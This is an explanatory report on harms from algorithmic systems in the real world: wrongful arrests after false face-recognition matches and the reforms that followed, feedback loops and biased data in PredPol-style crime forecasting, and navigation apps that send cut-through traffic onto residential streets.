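Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested after a false match are Black. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked algorithms now perform almost equally across groups, but a department may use an older one. The number of false matches in a group also depends on how many of its members are in the gallery and how often police search for them. All nine searches Detroit police ran in 2025 were for Black men. Nobody can work out how much each cause contributes without knowing the algorithm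 and gallery used in each case.

### Human checks and line-ups

Police rely on people to reject false matches, but people are poor at comparing strangers' faces. Grother describes a 2018 study in which forensic examiners and "super-recognisers", people with an unusual talent for faces, judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The groups were about equally accurate, but accuracy varied widely within each group. Grother concludes that software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, particularly when the people are tired, hurried or untrained. People may do better when they know the person well, or when a small feature that appears in only one photograph lets them rule out a match.

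Reviewing a candidate list is harder still because the software has already picked out the lookalikes. In a 2015 experiment by David White and colleagues, people reviewed candidate lists from software that screens passport applications. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the software at work did no better than students, although specially trained examiners did considerably better.

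These experiments measured people's skill but did not test whether they defer to a machine. The evidence that they do comes mainly from arrests. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, describes reports from January 2025 that officers had skipped standard investigative steps and relied on unconfirmed matches to build cases, harming at least eight people.

Officers often try to confirm a match by showing a witness the candidate's photograph alongside five "fillers", photographs of other people. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that has represented several of those arrested, argues that this makes mistakes more likely. The software selects the candidate for resembling the culprit, while police choose fillers who need only fit a general description. A witness who picks the most similar face will therefore tend to pick the candidate, even if the candidate is innocent.

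When face recognition software has found the suspect, a witness who picks the same person adds little evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police found the suspect through a number plate, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time. Being picked then raises the probability of guilt to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or 86%. If software found the suspect by their face, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 50% of the time, because the witness and the software are responding to the same resemblance. Being picked then raises the probability of guilt to only 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.50), or 55%.

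### Arrests after false matches

In 2018 somebody stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police ran a still from the shop's grainy video through face recognition software, which suggested an old driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams. They showed this photograph and five others to a Shinola employee, who picked Williams. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reports that the employee had not been there during the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. The employee therefore repeated the software's comparison, and the line-up added no eyewitness evidence.

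A detective used the match and the line-up to get a warrant, and police arrested Williams in 2020. Williams repeatedly told detectives he was not the man in the picture. His lawsuit alleged the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the city had no policy on face recognition at the time. Police later called the investigation "shoddy" (Michigan Public, *It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). The city paid Williams $300,000, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024).

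Detroit's first policy, from 2019, treated a face recognition match as a lead that could never be the sole basis for an arrest, and required an analyst to verify the match and a supervisor to approve it. In February 2023, police still arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking after a false match and a photo line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and it should have been easy to check whether the suspect was too. The line-up meant police technically had more than the match, as the policy required, but it added hardly any independent evidence. Little was added by the analyst and the supervisor, who had only compared the same two faces again.

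ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. According to the complaint, the department's policy similarly did not allow a match to establish a suspect's identity, but the detective relied on one without properly verifying it. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque.

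A more recent arrest led to a much longer detention. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, aged 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children. Face recognition had linked her to bank fraud that police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells such software, reports that she spent four months in jail, not six, and that records eventually cleared her. If so, checking those records first could have prevented her arrest and detention. Fargo's police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

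### The known cases and the missing totals

By April 2026 the ACLU knew of at least 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested because of false matches. One was Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland. The ACLU of Georgia reports that she left jail without a phone or money, lost her job because of the arrest and was still trying to recover five years later. Robert Dillon, a Florida man, spent a night in jail and used the title to his truck to post bond. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that the software had rated him a 93% match for a suspect in a city 300 miles away. In Louisiana, a sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to a man who had spent nearly a week in jail.

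The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher. A 2024 Washington Post investigation, as summarised by the AI Incident Database, found that police had arrested hundreds of people after face searches but seldom disclosed the searches. Defendants who never learn of a match cannot challenge it. Cases also become public late, as with Maryland's false match from 2021, so a growing count does not necessarily mean that police are making more mistakes.

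No one can calculate an error rate from the 14 known wrongful arrests, because most departments do not publish how many searches they run or how many arrests follow. Fourteen would be 1.4% of 1,000 arrests but 0.014% of 100,000, and the true number may be higher.

The same gap makes the benefits hard to measure. Detroit's police call the software a useful source of leads in violent crimes. Michigan's state police argue that without it, examiners would have to compare photographs by hand, which would slow investigations, cost more and put the public at greater risk. In 2018 police in Maryland used a face search to identify the gunman who had killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper, because a fingerprint check was taking too long. He was already in custody, so a wrong match would not have led officers to pursue someone else.

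Detroit spent almost $2.4 million on face recognition software before it stopped paying in 2022, but it has no figures on how many arrests or convictions resulted. In 2020, about 60% of the city's 115 searches produced a possible match, but that figure includes any false matches, so it doesn't measure success.

### Detroit's new rules

The settlement between Williams and Detroit, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), closes the loophole in the 2019 policy. Officers may no longer arrest someone or ask for a warrant based only on a face recognition match and a line-up. They need additional independent evidence, such as phone location data or DNA. They also need some independent evidence before they hold a photo line-up.

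Other rules address specific failures in the earlier cases:

- Only a witness who saw the suspect in person may take part in a line-up, which would have excluded the Shinola employee.
- The line-up may not include the photograph that the face search found. This helps only a little, because another photograph of the same person will show the same resemblance.
- An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search.
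- Each lead report must describe any flaws in the probe image and any edits to it. It must also warn that the result is always false if the culprit is not in the database.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest that follows.

Police may run face recognition searches only in cases of serious violent crime or home invasion, so a shoplifting case like the one against Williams would not qualify. An officer who violates the rules can be fired. Until June 2028, the court can enforce the settlement and the department may not weaken these protections.

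The clearest effect so far is that Detroit's police have almost stopped using the software. They ran about 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, and only one of the 9 produced a lead. The department attributes the decline to the new rules. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists no searches that violated the policy in the first weeks of January 2026, though the department compiles these reports itself. The city's three known misidentifications all predate the settlement, but with so few searches, the absence of a new one is only weak evidence that the checks work. There is also no evidence on whether the decline has left more crimes unsolved.

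The settlement also required the department to audit arrests that followed face searches between 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The department confirmed it had completed the audit but did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. The findings could provide a count of unsupported arrests alongside the total number that followed face searches, a combination other cities lack.

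At least 15 states now restrict or regulate police use of face recognition. New Jersey, for example, requires police to tell defendants when it was used, which makes wrongful matches easier to discover. Courts are also beginning to set limits. In November 2026 the federal judge in Osorio's case, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, a doctrine that often protects officials from lawsuits, so the case can proceed. The ruling gives other officers a reason to look for further evidence even where their department does not enforce its own rules.

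## Crime forecasts and police patrols

Police have also used software to decide where to patrol. One of the best-known products was PredPol, made by a company of the same name that started in 2012 and later became Geolitica. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) reports that almost 60 American cities used it by 2015. Each day the software gave officers a map of small squares where it predicted crime. Critics warned of a feedback loop in which patrols would add to the crime records that the software used to choose where to send them.

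### A model borrowed from earthquakes

An earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. A burglary can likewise raise the chance of another one nearby, because burglars often return to an area they know. PredPol's founders and their colleagues adapted a seismologists' model to this pattern, and Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe how it worked. They divided police districts into squares of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block, and estimated the crime rate in square n at time t as

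λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the tᵢ are the times of earlier crimes in that square. The background rate, μₙ, reflects how much crime the square had over the past year. Each earlier crime adds a temporary extra risk. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is the speed at which the extra risk fades.

In an invented example, a square has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. Just after a burglary, the rate rises from 0.01 to 0.03 crimes a day, three times the background. A week later, half of the extra risk has gone.

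At four each morning, the program re-estimated these rates from the past 365 days of records and put the 20 highest-ranked squares for each shift on a map. Officers received the map at roll call and visited the squares when they had time between other duties. The model used only the type, place and time of each crime. PredPol argued that excluding race eliminated the possibility of the civil rights violations seen with other systems.

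### Tests against human analysts

Mohler and colleagues compared the software with police analysts in Kent, England, and in the Southwest division of Los Angeles. Each side picked 20 squares per shift. The comparison used only squares that officers had not received, to keep patrols from affecting the result. The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the chosen squares.

| | Software | Analyst | Random squares |
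|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software did better than the analysts everywhere, but they were not hard to beat. In Southwest, a map that counted the past week's crimes correctly predicted 2.9% of crimes, and the analyst did no better. The software's advantage may have come largely from using a full year of records. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites an experiment in Pittsburgh where a moving average of past crime in each square correctly predicted more crimes than aftershock models did.

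The researchers also ran a field trial in three Los Angeles divisions. Each day, officers received either the software's map or an analyst's, chosen at random, and did not know that there were two kinds. On days with the software's map, crime was lower when officers spent more time in the squares. At average patrol levels, the estimated reduction was 7.4%, compared with a statistically insignificant 3.5% for the analysts' maps.

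The trial's estimates were too imprecise to show that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did, as Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler acknowledge in a later paper, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of programme evaluations, nevertheless describes the 7.4% as a significant improvement over the analysts' maps. Patrol time was also not random. Officers visited the squares in their spare time on shift, and they had less of it on days with more crime, so part of the link between more patrol time and less crime could arise without any deterrence.

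Two of the 2015 paper's authors had founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board. Trials of other forecasting systems had mixed results. Akpinar and colleagues describe one in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no reduction in crime, and the Pittsburgh trial, in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots.

### The urn model

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains a weakness in the analogy with earthquakes. Seismographs are everywhere, so they register an earthquake wherever it happens, but police records contain only crimes that somebody reported or an officer noticed. Like Amsterdam's past welfare investigations, these records have selective labels, and patrols help determine which crimes are recorded.

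*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates *discovered* incidents, which officers find on patrol, from *reported* incidents, which the public brings to the police. It then models the simplest case, in which one officer covers two districts, A and B, and the records contain only discovered incidents.

An urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in district A and a black ball for each crime recorded in district B. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both A's share of recorded crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

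Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour and every patrol in either district finds a crime. District A has a 50% chance of getting the first patrol. If the officer goes there, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and A's chance of getting the next patrol rises to 67%. A second patrol in A raises it to 75%, and a third to 80%. The chance that A gets all of the first three patrols is one in four, compared with one in eight if a coin toss decided each patrol.

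As balls accumulate, each new one changes the share less, and the share settles, but it can settle at any value. From this start every split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one district ends up with at least 90% of the patrols, although both have the same amount of crime. If patrols find crime less often, the share takes longer to settle, but the odds stay the same.

A real department starts with many records, so chance has less effect on the result. A's final share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 60 red and 40 black balls, that share averages 60% and will probably lie between 50% and 70%. When true crime rates are equal, the loop therefore tends to preserve an imbalance in the old records but does not, on average, enlarge it.

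When two districts have different crime rates, Ensign and colleagues prove that the one with more crime eventually receives all the patrols, even if officers find a crime on 11% of visits there and 10% in the other. For example, suppose officers find a crime on 20% of visits to district A and 10% of visits to district B, and a planner divides 100 patrols each month in proportion to the crimes found the month before. District A eventually receives all 100 patrols, whereas dividing them in proportion to the actual crime rates would give it about 67.

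| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 67 | 33 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 89 | 11 | 17.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 94 | 6 | 18.8 | 0.6 |

The first month's records give the right answer because the patrols were equal. After that, A has more recorded crime partly because it has more crime and partly because it has more patrols, but the planner attributes the whole difference to crime.

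How fast this happens depends on how long records are kept. The planner in the table uses only the last month's records. In the original urn, which keeps every ball, A would take about four years to reach 90%, starting with ten balls of each colour and with the same 100 patrols a month. If the rates were 11% and 10%, A would reach 90% in about two years with the planner, but would take billions of years with the urn. PredPol learned from one year of records, which is between these extremes. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish how far a city's patrols would drift in the few years it uses such a product.

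### Correcting for patrols

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered incidents before training the model on the rest. The probability of keeping an incident equals the *other* district's share of patrols. In month 3 of the example, A has 80% of the patrols, so the department keeps an average of 20% of the 16 crimes found there, or 3.2. It keeps an average of 80% of the two crimes found in B, or 1.6. This two-to-one ratio matches the true rates.

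The filter acts only on the data, so a department could apply it without access to the vendor's model, but it would need to know where patrols had gone and which crimes the officers had found themselves. Ensign and colleagues tried the filter on a version of PredPol in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the filter, the division of patrols varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right level. With it, the division still fluctuated, but around the right level.

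Mohler and colleagues, who invented the aftershock model, suggested in 2015 that future versions might include the times and places of patrols, because patrols seemed to change the crime that the model was meant to predict.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave the best-known demonstration of the loop in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's 2010 drug crime records to forecast where drug crime would occur in 2011, then compared the results with survey-based estimates of where drug users lived. According to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, they found that the algorithm would have disproportionately sent police to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

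Recorded incidents were distributed far more unevenly than estimated drug use. Ensign and colleagues, who reused the data, compared the area with the most recorded incidents (609) with a randomly chosen area that had 7. Estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area. That area would have received 61% of patrols if they had been divided in proportion to drug use, but in the researchers' urn simulation it ended up with all of them.

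One objection is that people may not commit drug crimes where they live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the records concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback does not depend on the estimates of drug use, because the algorithm will favour any place where patrols find extra crime. That is correct, but it assumes that patrols add more crimes to the records than they prevent.

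PredPol made a more basic objection, saying that its forecasts did not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. The Oakland study shows what the algorithm would do with data that depend heavily on police activity. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of burglary or car theft, which victims usually report.

### When victims supply the data

The public reports crime in both districts wherever the officer is, so these reports weaken the feedback loop. Suppose the model in the earlier example gives discovered and reported incidents equal weight, and people report crime at the same rate in both districts. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, A's share of patrols then settles at 73% instead of 100%, which is still above the correct share of 67%.

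In practice, police discoveries may be a small part of the data. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), roughly 80% of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and roughly 6% from police at the scene. If discoveries made up 6% of the records in the example, the loop would have little effect, with A's share settling at about 67.5%.

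This calculation assumes that victims everywhere are equally likely to call the police. Akpinar and colleagues tested the effect of unequal reporting, using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported it. Usaquén had the highest share of victims, 18% of residents, but only 13% of those victims went to the police, so about 2.3% of residents reported a crime. In Kennedy, 13% of residents were victims and 28% of those victims reported it, so about 3.6% of residents reported a crime. Kennedy therefore looks more dangerous in police records, though Usaquén had more victims per resident.

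The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey and trained a model like PredPol's on about four years of it. Each day they compared the 50 map squares that the model ranked highest with the 50 that had the highest true expected crime. When trained on all crimes, the model flagged about the right number of squares in every district. When trained only on reported crimes, it flagged 20% of the right number in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be flagged.

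Dividing the forecasts by each district's reporting rate brought the number of squares selected per district closer to the truth, but the squares selected within a district were often wrong. The correction multiplies every square in a district by the same factor, so it cannot recover crimes that went unreported on one street but not on the next. A simple moving average had the same problems, which suggests that the data caused them.

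This simulation has no feedback loop, because patrols do not affect the records. It still shows a lasting error, which the filter for discovered incidents would not reduce. The error may affect poor or minority neighbourhoods differently in different places. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported assaults between Black people more often than other assaults, and neighbourhood poverty had no consistent link with reporting.

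### Baltimore and ordinary hot-spot policing

A department that gives up forecasting software usually still sends officers to places with a lot of recorded crime. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) therefore compared PredPol's algorithm with this older practice, called *hot-spot policing*. They used one map of where crime was densest over the past month and another covering a year or more.

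The simulation covered 300 days of Baltimore's crime records, starting in January 2019. Each day the program placed officers in neighbourhoods, where each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime. The program used the detected crimes to update its forecast for the next day. The researchers ran eight scenarios 20 times each, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether the public also reported 40% of crimes.

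PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight scenarios. It had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five scenarios when the researchers compared average shares of police, and in six when they compared police with crime. But its performance tended to worsen faster. Police became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios with PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in three with the longer-period map. By the last day, the longer-period map detected the most crime in six scenarios.

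Training PredPol only on aggravated assaults shifted patrols toward Black neighbourhoods, while training it on all crimes shifted them toward White ones in most scenarios. In some scenarios the racial gap shrank for a time because patrols started out concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were moving toward the other's.

The study leaves out two things that could change these results. It treats the crimes in the police database as all the crimes that happened and applies the same reporting rate to every neighbourhood, so it excludes the error found in Bogotá. It also assumes that patrols never prevent crime. If they do, a heavily patrolled area may have fewer recorded crimes, and the next forecast would send fewer officers there.

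### Evidence from real patrols

Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles field trial to check whether the software led to racially biased arrests. The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days with the software's map and days with the analyst's map. Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on the software's days. Arrests and crime were both about twice as common in the software's marked squares as in the analysts' squares. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the software in the third.

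The trial is evidence that switching from an analyst to this software did not cause a large immediate change in who was arrested. It did not measure stops or searches that ended without an arrest. It also could not show whether arrests were already biased, because the same police force sent officers to hot spots on both groups of days.

The experiment also did not test the loop. The two kinds of map alternated in the same divisions for less than nine months, and both drew on the same crime records. If patrols on the software's days added crimes to those records, the analysts saw them too, so a loop would have affected both sides of the comparison. The software's squares stayed in place much longer than the analysts' squares. In Southwest, 62% of the software's squares were still on the map 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analysts'. A loop would produce this difference, but so would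 steady crime in the same blocks or a model that learns from a year of records.

The Markup and Gizmodo later obtained the forecasts and analysed 5.9 million of them from 38 places. Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino Neighborhoods* (2021) indicates that patrols were likely to fall more heavily on those neighbourhoods. The analysis could not distinguish between the possible reasons because nobody had an independent measure of crime in each neighbourhood.

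Jabri comes closest to observing the loop, in a working paper on an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the data, which changed the squares on the map. PredPol kept calculating the old squares but did not send them to officers, so Jabri could compare squares that officers received with similar squares that they did not.

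In the squares that officers received, serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, or nearly 30%, and did not appear to move to neighboring squares. Calls about gunshots rose by more than 0.5 per 1,000, a large increase on an average of 0.49. Officers may have heard the shots, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby. PredPol's training data included both kinds of incident. Patrols therefore raised one input and lowered others, so feedback could send either more or fewer patrols to a square, depending on which crimes a department includes. Here the fall was larger than the rise, which would tend to move patrols away from a square.

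The effects on arrests were less reassuring than in Los Angeles. In and around the marked squares, arrests for serious violent crime fell among White people but not among Black people. There was weaker evidence that traffic arrests of Black people rose. Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went. The study also measures only the immediate effect of a patrol, not what happens after many rounds of retraining.

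The runaway loop, in which patrols and crime records push each other further from the true pattern of crime, has so far appeared only in proofs and simulations. Jabri's study supports one step of the loop, that patrols can raise the number of recorded incidents, but it found the opposite for most of the crimes in its data. There is better evidence for two other harms. Software trained on uneven records can send police to the wrong places even without a loop, and patrols can widen racial gaps in arrests even while they reduce crime.

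### Why departments stopped using PredPol

In 2023 the newsroom that had mapped the forecasts checked 23,631 of them, made in 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 (under 0.5%) matched a later report of the predicted type of crime.

That figure is less at odds with the early tests than it seems. In Southwest, the software marked 20 squares for each of two shifts on 117 days, for a total of 4,680, and correctly predicted 46 crimes. Only about 1% of its forecasts were right, because serious crime is rare in any one block during one shift, yet it predicted more than twice as large a share of crimes as the analyst did. That share was the software's selling point in the tests, but an officer sent to an empty street would notice the false alarms.

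The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing its cost during the pandemic. A year earlier, their inspector general could not determine from the available data whether it worked. Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to adopt PredPol, banned predictive policing in June 2020 over concerns about racial bias. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took over parts of its business.

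Police still use software to direct patrols. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, 2026) describes one such system. Other tools select people rather than places. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays a September 2026 report by 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass names to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Such searches yield only discovered incidents, with no victims' reports to offset them. If the units learn from those results, the feedback loop in the urn model would be strongest here.

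## Navigation apps and traffic on residential streets

Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze direct drivers to particular streets. Their predicted arrival times are easy to check against completed trips. But a driver can arrive at the predicted time by a route that brings noise and danger to residents who don't use the app.

### How an app chooses a route

The app uses current and past traffic to forecast how long each stretch of road will take to drive. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's model, which treats roads as a network of connected segments and uses data from each segment to improve the forecasts for its neighbours. The model reduced bad arrival forecasts by more than 40% in cities such as Sydney, compared with Google's previous system.

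A route-finding program then adds up the forecast times along the possible routes and recommends the fastest, without taking into account the people who live along them. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, a dissertation from Alexandre Bayen's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, notes that this calculation uses no explicit information about primary schools, pedestrian crossings or difficult junctions. In 2021 Google Maps added routes that save fuel, but the calculation for these also leaves out residents. According to the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, these routes minimise each driver's own emissions, not total emissions.

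### When everyone takes the shortcut

In an invented example, 4,000 drivers make the same journey each morning. The highway takes 25 minutes no matter how many drivers use it. A side street takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars.

| Drivers on the side street | Minutes by side street | Minutes by highway | Total minutes, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 25 | 97,400 |
| 750 | 17.5 | 25 | 94,375 |
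| 1,500 | 25 | 25 | 100,000 |

At first only 200 drivers know the street, and each saves 13 minutes. Then everybody gets an app that always forecasts the travel times on the street and the highway correctly. Drivers keep switching until 1,500 of them use the street and it is no faster than the highway. Total travel time is now 100,000 minutes, the same as if the street were closed. The original 200 drivers no longer save any time, nobody else has gained any, and 1,500 cars now pass the residents' homes.

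This is a *Wardrop equilibrium*, in which no driver can save time by changing route. J. G. Wardrop described it in a 1952 paper on road traffic. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that the equilibrium doesn't minimise congestion because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. When 1,500 cars use the side street, one more driver would save no time by joining them but would delay each by a hundredth of a minute, or 15 minutes in all. With 750 cars, one more driver would save 7.5 minutes and delay the others by a total of 7.5 minutes, so total travel time is at its lowest.

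That split is best for the drivers, but it still sends almost four times as many cars past the houses as before the app. Suppose the noise and danger from each car were as bad for the residents, in total, as 11 minutes of lost time. The best number of cars on the street for drivers and residents together would then be 200.

### Leonia's closed streets

Leonia, a New Jersey town of about 9,000 people, is near the George Washington Bridge into New York. Cabannes cites its mayor, Judah Zeigler, as saying traffic on Fort Lee Road rose from 4,000 vehicles a day in 2014 to 14,000 in 2017. Engineers design roads of that type for fewer than 6,300 a day. Police said more than 2,000 vehicles often came through town from one highway exit, according to Fox 5 NY's *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*. Queues kept residents from leaving their driveways, and the town worried about delays to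 ambulances and fire engines.

In January 2018 Leonia closed about 60 streets during rush hours to anyone who did not live there or have a destination there. Drivers faced a $200 fine, but Zeigler told BTPM (2018) that police had issued none by May. The closures worked mainly by changing navigation maps. Daily Voice reports that the police chief got navigation companies to mark the streets as restricted, and that this was effective. The closures also kept customers away, and one café owner said sales had fallen by at least 30%, according to CBS News' *Leonia's Traffic Ban Faces Backlash From Businesses*.

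Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer, sued the town, and the state's transportation department joined the case. In *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, Judge Bariso (2018) declared the closures void because they affected a state road and the town had not obtained the department's approval. CBS News reports that the town had to take down its signs and tell Waze and other apps that the streets were open.

Leonia passed revised ordinances, which the state's transportation commissioner rejected without examining the town's evidence. The Appellate Division of New Jersey Superior Court ordered a proper review in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020). The commissioner rejected the ordinances again, and the court upheld that decision in April 2022.

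That last ruling, *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2022), casts doubt on the usual account of Leonia as a town overrun by app users. The state's traffic counts indicated that the rush-hour patterns were "not attributable to cut-through traffic exiting the highways" to reach the bridge. The town's case relied heavily on a study from 1998, long before such apps existed. But the ruling does not include the state's counts, so readers cannot compare them with the mayor's. The mayor's figures suggest a large rise in traffic but do not show where the drivers were going or why they were there.

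### Traffic counts in California

The best measurements come from the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles. Cabannes reports that between 2013 and 2017, evening rush-hour traffic leaving the freeway rose by half at one exit and threefold at another. Google Maps commonly suggested routes through both exits. As in the invented example, travel times on four routes beside the freeway rose by about 20%, or five minutes, from 2014 to 2015, while the freeway's stayed at about 15 minutes. Either too few cars had left the freeway to speed it up, or other drivers had taken their place.

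Road detectors count cars but don't record where they are going, so some of the increase may have come from people with business in the area, though Cabannes doubts that this explains all of it. The freeway remained faster on average than the side routes, so leaving it could have saved time only when it was unusually congested.

In the Echo Park neighbourhood of Los Angeles, apps sent drivers over Baxter Street, which has a 32% gradient. Drivers could not see oncoming traffic over the crest, and some cars spun into gardens. In May 2018 the city made two blocks one-way downhill.

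In Fremont, commuters left the I-680 freeway for Mission Boulevard and nearby streets. The City of Fremont estimated that about 40% of the cars on one part of the boulevard were only passing through. It blamed navigation apps, along with a shortage of housing near Silicon Valley's jobs and a severe winter that had closed other roads. A 2019 traffic study that tracked vehicles found that 10% of the afternoon traffic expected on the freeway was using the boulevard or a nearby parkway instead. ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse* describes Google Maps offering a route through the city that would cut a 32-minute drive to 28 minutes. Waze was sending drivers past a high school at about three o'clock, as students were leaving.

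Cabannes also analysed 69 newspaper articles about harm from such routing, of which 39 mentioned safety, 23 congestion, and 16 noise or quality of life. These are counts of complaints, and nobody has established how many crashes the apps have caused. For example, a bus killed a pedestrian on Fort Lee Road in 2014, but that was at the start of the period when the mayor said traffic had grown.

### How the effects change with app use

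*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management Services* (2017) simulated traffic on a freeway and its neighbouring roads as the share of drivers with an app rose. With no apps, most traffic stayed on the freeway, which was slow, while the neighbouring roads were fast. As app use grew, travel times converged and more cars moved to the neighbouring roads, which handle heavy traffic less efficiently because they have traffic lights and stop signs.

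In Cabannes's model of Los Angeles, one side road was a shortcut for app users until about 35% of drivers had an app. In a more detailed simulation of the I-210, the apps' advice became less effective when more than 30% of drivers used them, if the apps did not account for how their own recommendations affected traffic. At these levels of use, the apps' forecasts begin to fail because many drivers receive the same advice and slow traffic on the recommended road.

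More app use can shorten journeys or lengthen them. Cabannes tested two versions of a small artificial network. As app use rose, everyone's journey got shorter in one version and longer in the other, where even drivers without an app had longer journeys. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated Florence, Milan and Rome and found that navigation services reduced carbon dioxide emissions when traffic was light.

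### Time saved and the companies' replies

*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app's users saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. For users whom the app moved to a different route, the estimates were 12.5% and 3.4%. The researchers worked for Google and used traffic data from the pandemic, when roads were emptier. They expected larger savings as congestion returned.

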